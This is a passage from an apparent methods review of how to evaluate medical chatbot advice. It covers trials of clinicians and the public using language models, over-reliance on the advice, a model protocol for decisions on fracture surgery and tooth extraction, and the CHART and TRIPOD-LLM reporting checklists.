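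Mixed-effects models cannot make up for having too few raters or cases. Three raters are too few to estimate how much raters in general differ, and three cases provide almost no basis for estimating the variation between patients. With so few raters, it is safer to report each rater's results separately and draw conclusions only about those raters.

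## What happens when clinicians and patients use the advice

Even a large, well-analysed test of a chat system measures only the quality of its answers. Whether a patient loses a tooth or has an operation depends on what someone does after reading an answer, so studies also need to measure the quality of the final decisions people make when using the system.

### How a good answer becomes a bad decision

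Suppose a system gives the right advice on surgery for 80 of 100 patients. Working alone, a general doctor decides correctly for 60 of them and a hand surgeon for 90. In the cases where the system and the general doctor disagree, the system is right 28 times and the doctor 8 times. Against the hand surgeon, the system is right 6 times and the surgeon 16 times. The number of correct final decisions then depends on how each of them handles the disagreements:

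| Response to contrary advice | General doctor | Hand surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows it | 60 | 90 |
| Follows half of it, right or wrong | 70 | 85 |
| Always follows it | 80 | 80 |
| Follows 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice | 81 | 92 |

The general doctor benefits even from following the system blindly, but it can harm the surgeon, who benefits only by telling good advice from bad. In *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) call this skill "appropriate reliance" and treat it as separate from the quality of the resulting plan.

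### What a randomized study compares

A randomized study assigns the system at random, so any difference in skill between the groups is due to chance. Most trials randomize the clinicians. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) randomized the consultations instead, so each physician worked both with and without help and served as their own comparison. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi, 2026) randomized teams. Students in a team decide together, so the 41 students, in groups of four to six, made up between seven and ten independent units.

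The result also depends on what the comparison group may use. A system will look more useful when compared with unaided memory than when compared with a search engine and a medical reference site. Raters should score each participant's final decision without knowing whether that person had access to the system.

Some studies have no comparison group and test the same people twice. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians worked through 40 cases alone and then again with a model's help, on the same day. People may do better the second time they read a case even without help, and this design cannot separate that effect from the model's. A second group that answers twice without the model would measure the effect of rereading alone.

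### Physicians with GPT-4

The best-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), randomized 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4 in November and December 2023. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google, and had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Raters scored the whole answer without knowing which group the physician was in.

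The same team's trial of management advice, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), randomized 92 physicians between November 2023 and April 2024. It revealed five cases in stages, and participants could not change earlier answers.

| | Usual resources | Usual resources and GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
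| Management (mean score) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

In the diagnosis trial, access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to physicians' scores (2 points, confidence interval −4 to 8), although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. All 22 physicians whose chat records survived had used GPT-4, so lack of use does not explain the result.

The 92% needs some caution because it comes from three runs on six cases, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over physicians working without it runs from 2 to 30 points. A researcher had also developed the prompt carefully and pasted in the full case. The 92% is a score, not the share of diagnoses GPT-4 found, and the scoring rewarded complete lists of findings, which a model produces easily but a physician short of time may not.

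In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored significantly higher, by 6.5 points after statistical adjustment (2.7 to 10.2), and took about two minutes longer per case. Expert panels gave points for every answer they considered reasonable, so a score of 43% is not a failing grade. But they did not deduct points for wrong answers, which favours longer responses.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in a preprint of this trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, that length alone might explain the advantage. For the journal version, the team adjusted for the number of characters, and the advantage fell to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). Like other adjustments for length, this one may overcorrect. Raters judged that 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it carried a risk of severe harm. The trial is good evidence that GPT-4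 helped physicians write more complete plans, but little evidence that the plans were safer.

### Members of the public

Patients know less than clinicians, so they are less able to check an answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 people in Britain on ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use.

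When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the comparison group. Even with all the facts, the models did not give good advice on what level of care to seek.

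### Facts left out, advice ignored, errors followed

In 16 of the 30 conversations the Oxford team examined closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the relevant information. The rugby player with the torn finger tendon could easily write that his finger is swollen after a match without mentioning that he cannot bend the tip. A system that would recognise the injury from a full vignette might then recommend taping the finger.

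Physicians also differ in what they enter into a chatbot. According to Barone and colleagues, physicians' chat records showed that some pasted the whole case, while others copied selected parts, wrote a summary or typed short searches. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* also includes interviews in which physicians worked through such cases with GPT-4. The written cases included every fact, but a surgeon in a clinic has to notice a fact before typing it, so omissions could matter more there.

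Correct advice also goes unused. GPT-4o named at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with the Oxford participants, but the participants named one in their final answers only about half as often.

The clearest measurement of whether clinicians follow AI advice comes from Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) studied a tool based on GPT-4o that commented automatically on what clinicians entered in patients' records and showed a red signal for critical concerns. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Across all 1,000, clinicians followed the advice fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

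The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had fully followed the advice in at most 195 of these cases, so in at least 521 they had wrongly set aside some or all of it. A clinician may have known something that was not in the record, but that is unlikely to explain hundreds of cases.

#### Measuring over-reliance

Measuring how often people follow wrong advice is harder, because a person can make the same mistake without the advice. Cusacovich and colleagues handled this problem well. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o generated suggested diagnoses from every conversation, but displayed them in only some of the consultations. In the others, the physicians had no diagnostic aids.

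When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. The effect of seeing the error is the 17-percentage-point difference, so reporting only the 55.8% would overstate it about threefold. The difference was not statistically significant.

Overall, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their three final choices in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. Their first choice was correct more often with the assistant (57.0% versus 47.8%), but this difference was not statistically significant. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

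Another approach is to plant errors in the model's suggestions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in which 44 physicians received a model's suggestions on six cases. For half of the physicians, the suggestions contained serious planted errors in three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other half. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which did not fully protect them from the errors. Because the trial had no untrained group, it cannot show whether the training helped.

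Sánchez also reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases (30%), which Sánchez points out is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. But GPT-5 Pro was wrong about 36% of the time on hand X-rays, so a surgeon in training who asks a chat system to read one may face errors about as often as these radiologists did.

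#### When the advice changes

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient who had felt short of breath after a walk, answered four questions, consulted GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. Randomization decided only which patient they saw, and everyone had GPT-4, so part of the rise could come from answering twice.

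Only 12% of the physicians initially chose the correct first step, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. The GPT-4 answers prepared in 2023 supported sending the patient to the emergency department, but by May 2024 ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have confirmed the mistake for physicians just as willing to listen to its advice.

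Clinicians may also lose skill over time. Sánchez cites a study of 19 endoscopists that measured how often they found growths in the bowel without AI, before and after their clinics introduced detection software. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomized and covered three months before and three months after the change, so other factors could explain the fall. The software also marked images, and written advice may not have the same effect.

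### Outcomes for patients

Better decisions on paper may not improve patients' health. The Kenyan trial measured health outcomes in 16 primary-care clinics between April and July 2025. Agweyu and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers, who are clinicians with a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool. Their 9,691 patients did not know which group their clinician was in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

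Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it (0.55 to 1.08). Neither result establishes a benefit or a harm. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, and another had 90 and 585. The adjustment would reverse the direction of the difference if treatment failed more often in clinics where many clinicians happened to have the tool.

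Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, and reviewers were more likely to rate their treatment plans higher (odds ratio 1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). A study that assessed only the plans would therefore have reported a clear success.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller benefit. For 80% power, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² × 1.5

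patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and the factor of 1.5, which the team assumed, allows for the similarity between patients of the same clinician. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the two groups together would need about 32,000 patients. Outcomes measured on a scale, such as pain, grip strength or the fit of the bite, need far fewer, because every patient contributes information and not only the few whose treatment fails.

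#### The orthodontic trial

Orthodontics has a randomized trial with such an outcome. Santonocito, Cicciù and Ronsivalle (2025), in *Evaluation of the impact of AI-based chatbot on orthodontic patient education*, gave 50 adults starting treatment a chatbot and another 50 the usual leaflets, then examined their teeth and gums after five weeks. Allaf and colleagues cite the trial as showing that the chatbot improved both oral hygiene and knowledge. The results support only part of that:

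| | Leaflets | Chatbot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gum inflammation (0–4), start and five weeks | 0.93, 1.27 | 0.90, 1.03 | <0.001 |
| Plaque (0–3), start and five weeks | 0.98, 1.20 | 0.86, 1.02 | 0.185 |
| Whole questionnaire (0–44) | 23.9 | 28.3 | 0.078 |
| Knowledge questions (0–8) | 2.95 | 3.00 | 0.34 |

Gum health worsened in both groups, as it often does when treatment starts, but less in the chatbot group. The groups did not differ significantly in plaque or questionnaire results.

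The averages in the last row are calculated from the published counts of answers and are practically identical. The paper, however, reports median knowledge scores of 3 for leaflets and 8 for the chatbot. Eight is the highest possible score, but according to the same counts, nobody in the chatbot group got full marks on the second question, so nobody in that group could have scored 8.

Other figures are also doubtful. The tables of patient characteristics and questionnaire answers list 20 people per group instead of 50. The printed standard deviation for the chatbot group's starting gum scores is 0.01, which would mean that 50 people had almost identical scores, while the team had planned for 0.88. If the true spread was close to 0.88, the difference in gum inflammation could easily be due to chance.

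The chatbot was also quite unlike ChatGPT, because it opened with a menu of four options and gave predetermined answers that orthodontists had based on professional guidelines. This design prevents invented advice, but Santonocito and colleagues acknowledge that it limits how well the answers can fit an individual patient. The trial is best read as a test of a more convenient way to give patients the kind of information found in a leaflet.

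No trial seems to have randomized hand surgeons or orthodontists to make treatment decisions with or without a chat system. Barone and colleagues searched for such evidence across surgery in September 2026, and they consider the randomized trials on general medical cases only indirect evidence for surgical decisions.

### Whether the gap will close

Many researchers conclude from these trials that testing a system alone overstates its benefit. The diagnosis trial and the Oxford study strongly support this, because in both, the model did far better alone than the people who used it. The Kenyan trial also shows that good advice can go unused even when it appears on the screen automatically.

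Others expect better systems and better-trained users to close the gap. The trials that name a commercial model used GPT-4, GPT-4o or other models from 2023 and 2024, all since replaced. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' two trials had little or no instruction in using GPT-4. Results also vary with the task. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed cases of joint and immune disease, and 77.5% of answers were correct with a language model, compared with 32.4% without. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model made the correct diagnosis, and none of those without one did.

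Barone and colleagues describe a smaller gain among 20 clinicians who used AMIE, a research system from Google. The clinicians using AMIE included the correct diagnosis in a list of ten in 51.7% of difficult published cases, compared with 44.4% for clinicians using ordinary search tools.

How people work with the system may matter as much as the model. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a version of GPT-4 that was built in response to the disappointing diagnosis trial and instructed to collaborate with the clinician on the diagnosis. Cusacovich and colleagues interpret the newer studies as a sign that gains may depend more on training or a planned way of working than on access alone.

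The optimistic view is plausible when patients leave out facts, because a system can ask for them, for example by asking the rugby player whether he can bend his fingertip. It is less convincing when the advice is wrong. As systems improve, following them blindly does less harm on average, but users who rarely see an error may also check less carefully.

The students' large gain fits the invented example of the general doctor, who had much to gain because the system could supply knowledge the doctor lacked. A family doctor deciding whether a child needs an orthodontist, or an emergency nurse looking at an injured finger, is in a similar position. An experienced hand surgeon has less to gain and more to lose from following a wrong suggestion, so a trial in one of these groups would not show whether the advice helps the others.

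## A model protocol and the reporting rules

A sound comparison starts from a single decision, such as whether to operate on a fracture in the neck of the fifth metacarpal, which Atkinson and Cuomo studied in Melbourne. This decision suits a comparison because the fracture is common and a randomized trial has compared the two main treatments.

In *Conservative treatment versus transverse pinning in fifth metacarpal neck fractures* (2023), Zawam, Abdelrazek and colleagues randomized 90 adults whose broken bone was bent by 30 to 70 degrees and followed 84 of them for a year. Half got a plaster splint, and the other half had the bone pinned to its neighbour with wires. Disability scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 2.9 with the splint and 2.1 with the wires, and grip strength was 90% and 92% of that in the other hand. Fourteen of the 42 splinted patients lost the normal shape of the knuckle,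 but none complained about it. Two of the 42 pinned patients had a superficial infection.

The trial excluded patients with a clear reason for surgery, such as a rotated finger or a bend of more than 70 degrees. Advice from a chat system therefore matters most for those patients and for patients with mild fractures who might have an unnecessary operation.

### One decision from start to finish

The team first writes the claim it hopes to publish, because every later choice depends on it. Here the claim is that the system, given a patient's referral note and X-ray report, is no more than 10 points worse at choosing between surgery and no surgery than hand surgeons who read the same documents.

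The study includes every adult with a closed fracture of this kind who comes to any of six clinics in one year, in order of arrival, so that nobody can pick cases that suit the system. The team removes names and other identifying details but leaves the rest of the documents unchanged, because a clinic could give a system the same documents before the specialist's visit. If the hospital forbids sending the documents to a company, the team has to test an open model on its own computers.

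Twelve hand surgeons serve as the comparison group, and three of them read each file so that the result doesn't depend on one surgeon's habits. The team also records what the treating surgeon chose in the clinic, to show how much the written file leaves out.

For the system, the team fixes the full dated version of the model, access through the API, default temperature and reasoning settings, no web search and no custom instructions. It submits all the files within one week. Another team can then repeat the test. The prompt, which the surgeons also receive, is:

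> A patient has a fracture of the neck of the fifth metacarpal. Read the referral note and the X-ray report. Choose one: (A) treatment without an operation, (B) an operation, (C) not possible to decide from these documents. If you choose C, name the missing fact. Then give your reasons, the follow-up and any warnings in at most 100 words.

The prompt asks for one choice, so answers such as "a wire if unstable, a splint otherwise" earn no credit. It gives the model no role, because a role might make the model more likely to recommend surgery. The team tests the wording on 20 older cases that do not count towards the result. It then submits each file five times in separate conversations and scores the share of correct answers, so that one lucky answer does not determine the score for a case.

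Five other hand surgeons set the reference standard. They rate surgery and no surgery separately from 1 to 9, as the physicians in the NOHARM study did, so that both can be acceptable. They also see the X-rays, a photograph of the clenched fist, the treating surgeon's findings and the patient's wishes, because a referral note may omit a crossed finger. They do not see the treatment given or anyone's answers. The main measure excludes patients for whom they find both options acceptable or are uncertain. Splints, plaster and strapping count as no surgery, because none of them has proved better than the others. *A Comparative Retrospective Study on Surgical Versus Conservative Treatment* cites a Cochrane review with that finding.

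#### Harm grades and raters

The rubric covers the written reasons as well as the choice, because a correct choice can come with dangerous follow-up advice. A panel would have to approve these sample grades:

| Error | Harm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No operation, although the little finger crosses its neighbour | Severe | The finger can heal crossed, and correcting it takes a larger operation |
| An operation for an unrotated fracture bent by less than 30 degrees | Moderate | The patient risks infection and stiffness for little or no gain |
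| No follow-up X-ray for a badly bent fracture in a splint | Moderate | The bone can slip further before anyone notices |
| No warning that the knuckle may stay flat | Mild | A third of the splinted patients in the trial lost its shape, without complaint |

Six further surgeons grade one of the system's answers and one surgeon's answer for each patient, and two of them grade each text. The word limit and a common layout help hide the author. At the end, the graders guess who wrote each text, which tests whether the blinding worked.

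#### The main measure and the number of patients

The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The rule "never operate" scores 50% on this measure whatever the mix of patients, even though it matched the Melbourne consultant in 93% of cases. An answer of C, which declines to decide, earns half a point for both the system and the surgeons, so a system that always answers C also scores 50%.

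The number of patients depends on the share p who need surgery. If the system and the surgeons are equally good and disagree on 20% of the patients in each group, the variance of the difference in balanced accuracy is 0.20 ÷ [4 × p × (1 − p) × n]. For 80% power with a margin of 10 points, that gives

n = 157 ÷ [4 × p × (1 − p)]

The required sample size, n, is 157 if half the patients need surgery, 283 if one in six do (the Melbourne panel's judgement), and about 630 if one in fifteen do (the consultant's). The protocol assumes one in six. It also assumes that the study's panel will accept either option for a fifth of the patients, who will then not count in the main measure. The team therefore enrols 360 patients. About 288 of them will count, and 48 of those will need surgery. The Melbourne clinic saw 30 patients in six months, so six clinics of that size would need a year to enrol 360.

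After 100 patients, the team checks what share need surgery, without looking at the system's answers, and extends the study if the share is lower than planned. A much lower share would make the study too small to support any conclusion.

For each patient, the team subtracts the surgeons' share of correct answers from the system's. It averages these differences separately for patients who do and do not need surgery, then takes the mean of the two averages. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly draws random samples of the patients and surgeons and recalculates this mean. The claim holds if the whole interval lies above −10 points.

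The study also reports sensitivity, specificity and severe errors separately, because balanced accuracy can hide dangerously poor performance in one group. Even if the system advises surgery for all 48 patients who need it, its true rate of missed operations could be as high as 6%.

The team publicly registers the claim, prompt, margin and analysis code before the first query, so that nobody can change the main measure after seeing which measure favours the system.

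### What changes for tooth extraction

| | Fifth-metacarpal fracture | Tooth extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | Consecutive patients, about one in six needing surgery | Half needing extraction, half not |
| Clear cases needed | 283 | 314, or 157 of each kind |
| Cases where either answer is acceptable | Perhaps a fifth | A fifth to a quarter |
| Material | Referral note and X-ray report | Measurements in words, then photographs, dental models and X-rays in a separate test |
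| Extra test | Severe errors reported separately | Needless extractions must pass a 10-point margin of their own |
| Time until the outcome is known | About a year | Several years, including the time after the braces come off |

The even split is for the extra test. Removing a healthy tooth cannot be undone, so the team needs 157 patients who should keep their teeth. Including another 157 who need extractions makes both kinds of error equally easy to measure. Consecutive patients would be a poor substitute because the share who have extractions changes over time. *Evaluation of four machine learning methods in predicting orthodontic extraction decision* gives rates of 30% in 1953, 76% in 1968 and 28% in 1993. The team should therefore also recalculate the results for the rate in its own clinic. The range for unclear cases comes from *Prediction of Orthodontic Extraction Decisions Using Machine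 Learning Algorithms*, which reports that even experienced orthodontists are unsure about 20–25% of patients.

Images matter more here than for the fracture, where one report covers most of the findings. Orthodontists base the decision on clinical examinations, photographs, models and radiographs, as *Effectiveness of Machine Learning in Predicting Orthodontic Tooth Extractions* notes. If a system fails with the images but succeeds with the measurements, it can make the decision but can't read the images well enough.

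Companies will have replaced the system before anyone knows how the patients' teeth settled, so the panel's judgement has to serve as the standard. The stored cases allow a rerun on later models. Specialised programs that learned from past extraction decisions are a stronger competitor than "never extract". The studies in *AI in orthodontic treatment planning* report accuracies of about 80% to 94% for these programs, so an orthodontist may have little use for a chat system that does worse.

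### The CHART statement

The CHART statement, published in August 2025 as *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, is a checklist to help a team describe its finished study fully enough for others to judge. Its developers started from the 137 studies reviewed by Huo and colleagues and drew up 120 candidate items. They invited 1,043 people, including clinicians, statisticians, journal editors and patients, to vote on the items in two survey rounds, and 531 took part in both. A panel of 48, including four patients, settled the list in three meetings in 2024. Researchers then tried the draft on published studies until no new comments came up. Nine journals published the final checklist, which has 12 items with 39 subitems.

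The table shows what authors have to report under each item and what two published studies reported. The first is the Melbourne study. The second, *Evaluation of the Reliability of AI-Based Large Language Models* (Sorel, Gurrala and Tadinada, 2025), turned ten published orthodontic case reports into written summaries and asked GPT-4o and Gemini for treatment plans. Two orthodontists and a resident rated the plans from 1 (best) to 4. Both studies appeared before CHART, the orthodontic one by a single day, so the table shows which details a reader can find, not whether the researchers broke a rule.

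| Item | What authors report | Atkinson and Cuomo | Sorel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Title and abstract | That the study assesses a chatbot; a structured abstract | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Background | Reasons, aims, intended users | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Model identifiers | Name, version, release date, open or proprietary | Product name only | Names, but two different ones for Gemini |
| 4. Model details | Whether anyone adapted the model, and how | No | Partly |
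| 5. Prompts | Who wrote them, how, and the full text | One patient's report | One of ten prompts |
| 6. Queries | Access route, date, place, separate chats, all answers | One answer, no query dates | One answer per system, with its date |
| 7. Evaluation | Reference standard, who judged, blinding | Yes | Scale and raters, no reference standard or blinding |
| 8. Sample size | How the team chose it | No | No |
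| 9. Analysis | Statistics, and whether answers repeat | Statistics only | Statistics only |
| 10. Results | Agreement, kinds of error, harmful answers | Agreement, no harm grading | All ratings, no harm grading |
| 11. Discussion | Other evidence, limits, implications | Yes | Yes |
| 12. Open science | Conflicts, funding, ethics, protocol, data | No protocol | No protocol |

(For item 12 the table covers only the protocol.)

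No one could repeat either study exactly. In the orthodontic study, the model is "Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental" in the abstract but "Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental", a different model, in the methods.

#### Reported in full and still wrong

*Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* describes CHART as "a reporting guideline rather than a critical appraisal tool". As with MI-CLEAR-LLM, a complete checklist shows what a team did but does not guarantee a sound design.

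The orthodontic study by Sorel and colleagues is a clear example for item 9. They name their agreement measure, Krippendorff's alpha, print its formula, and report values of 0.935 for the ratings of ChatGPT's plans and 0.692 for Gemini's. But recalculating alpha from all 60 ratings, which they also print, gives about 0.48 for ChatGPT and 0.16 for Gemini. Of the 30 ratings of ChatGPT's plans, 28 are a 2 and the other two, both for the same case, are a 3. When ratings are this uniform, a single split case lowers alpha sharply.

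The study also treats high agreement as a sign of good plans, although raters can agree that a plan is poor. The ratings themselves are more useful. ChatGPT did better, averaging 2.1 to Gemini's 2.9 (lower is better), but a 2 means that the plan "omits important information", and no rater gave any plan a 1. Reporting the ratings in full did help, because readers could not have spotted the error without them.

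A study can also complete the reporting checklist and still have gaps in its design. One *CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, for a study that collected 450 answers from five chat systems, marks the reference standard and the protocol as not applicable and lists no repeat queries. This is honest reporting, and it lets readers see that the study has no agreed right answers to score against.

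### TRIPOD-LLM and DECIDE-AI

CHART is for studies in which researchers put questions to a chat system and evaluate its answers. CHART's developers recommend adding the established CONSORT checklist for a randomized trial, or the established STROBE checklist for a study that follows patients over time.

TRIPOD-LLM, from July 2024, is broader and covers language models for any health-care task, including models that the researchers built or adapted. Which items apply depends on the study design and the task. The completed form in *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2026) includes items that go beyond CHART, such as the last date of training and the model's place in the care pathway. CHART fits the fracture protocol better, but TRIPOD-LLM would become more important if the team adapted a model to its own patients' records.

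DECIDE-AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) applies later, when clinicians first use an AI decision aid with patients on a small scale. It predates ChatGPT and covers every kind of AI decision support.

These checklists do not fully cover newer systems. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which reports against both CHART and TRIPOD-LLM, notes that neither has a dedicated item for automated graders or for the software that lets a model search and use tools over many steps. A team that uses such graders or software has to describe them without guidance from the checklists.

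### How well studies comply

No published audit seems to have checked studies against CHART. The largest audit of related items, the radiology review by Suh and colleagues, covers 246 studies published up to December 2024. Only 28% of them gave the exact model version, 36% the date of access, 41% the full prompts and 23% the number of attempts.

Reporting did not visibly improve after TRIPOD-LLM was published. The share of studies that reported full prompts fell from 52% to 30%, and no other reporting item changed significantly after correction for multiple testing. But the "after" group covers only five months, and most of those papers were probably written before their authors could have read the checklist, so the audit provides little evidence on whether checklists work in the long run.

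Smaller audits in other specialties found similar gaps. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked 23 studies against TRIPOD-LLM and found that researchers often left out prompt details and seldom shared code. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies and found that none gave its prompts in full and only one cited a reporting guideline.

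Some teams now use CHART, with mixed effects on study design. *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* describes completing the checklist before collecting data, when it can still change the plan. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, a comparison run on 1 July 2026, followed CHART in its reporting but had no registered protocol or sample size calculation.

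### Cost and a staged design

Such a study may take more staff time than a clinical department can spare. It needs little computing, since running 360 files five times makes only 1,800 short queries. But if preparing a file takes half an hour, a panel rating or a comparison surgeon's answer three minutes, and a harm grade two minutes, the fracture study needs about 370 hours of people's time, or nine working weeks, spread over six clinics. Language models can do part of this work. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) suggests using them to find eligible cases in the records and to grade answers, while people check a sample.

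The objection still holds for a single clinic, which would need six years to recruit the patients. But six clinics running separate 30-patient studies, each with its own prompt and scoring, would spend almost as much per patient and could not answer the question. Departments can share one protocol and stop early when a system is clearly unsuitable.

#### A cheap screening test

One surgeon writes 20 pairs of vignettes. The two patients in a pair are identical except for one fact that determines whether they need surgery, such as whether the little finger crosses its neighbour. The team submits all 40 vignettes and rejects any system that makes more than two errors among the 20 patients who need surgery or among the 20 who do not. A system that is right on 95% of such patients has a 92% chance of passing each half, and one that is right on 70% has a 4% chance. The test takes a day or two and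 shows only whether a system responds to the most obvious facts. A system that recommends the same treatment to everyone, as GPT-4o did in Yin's extraction study, fails.

#### The graded comparison

Only systems that pass the screening test go on to the full protocol with real patients. The full protocol is the most expensive stage before a system affects any patient's care, and a screening test that removes three of four candidates avoids most of the grading. If a system fails to meet the 10-point margin, the department has no reason to start a trial.

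#### A trial with users

Before a trial, a few clinicians should use the system with patients under supervision, so the team can learn whether staff type in the facts the system needs. DECIDE-AI covers this stage, and *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) is an example from a primary-care clinic.

The trial would randomize the emergency doctors who see these fractures first, because they have more to gain than hand surgeons. It should measure whether the doctors' final decisions match the panel's, and count needless referrals and rotated fingers that went unnoticed until they had healed. Disability a year later would be a poor main outcome, because in the trial by Zawam and colleagues it averaged less than 3 points out of 100 with either treatment, which leaves almost no room for better advice to reduce it.
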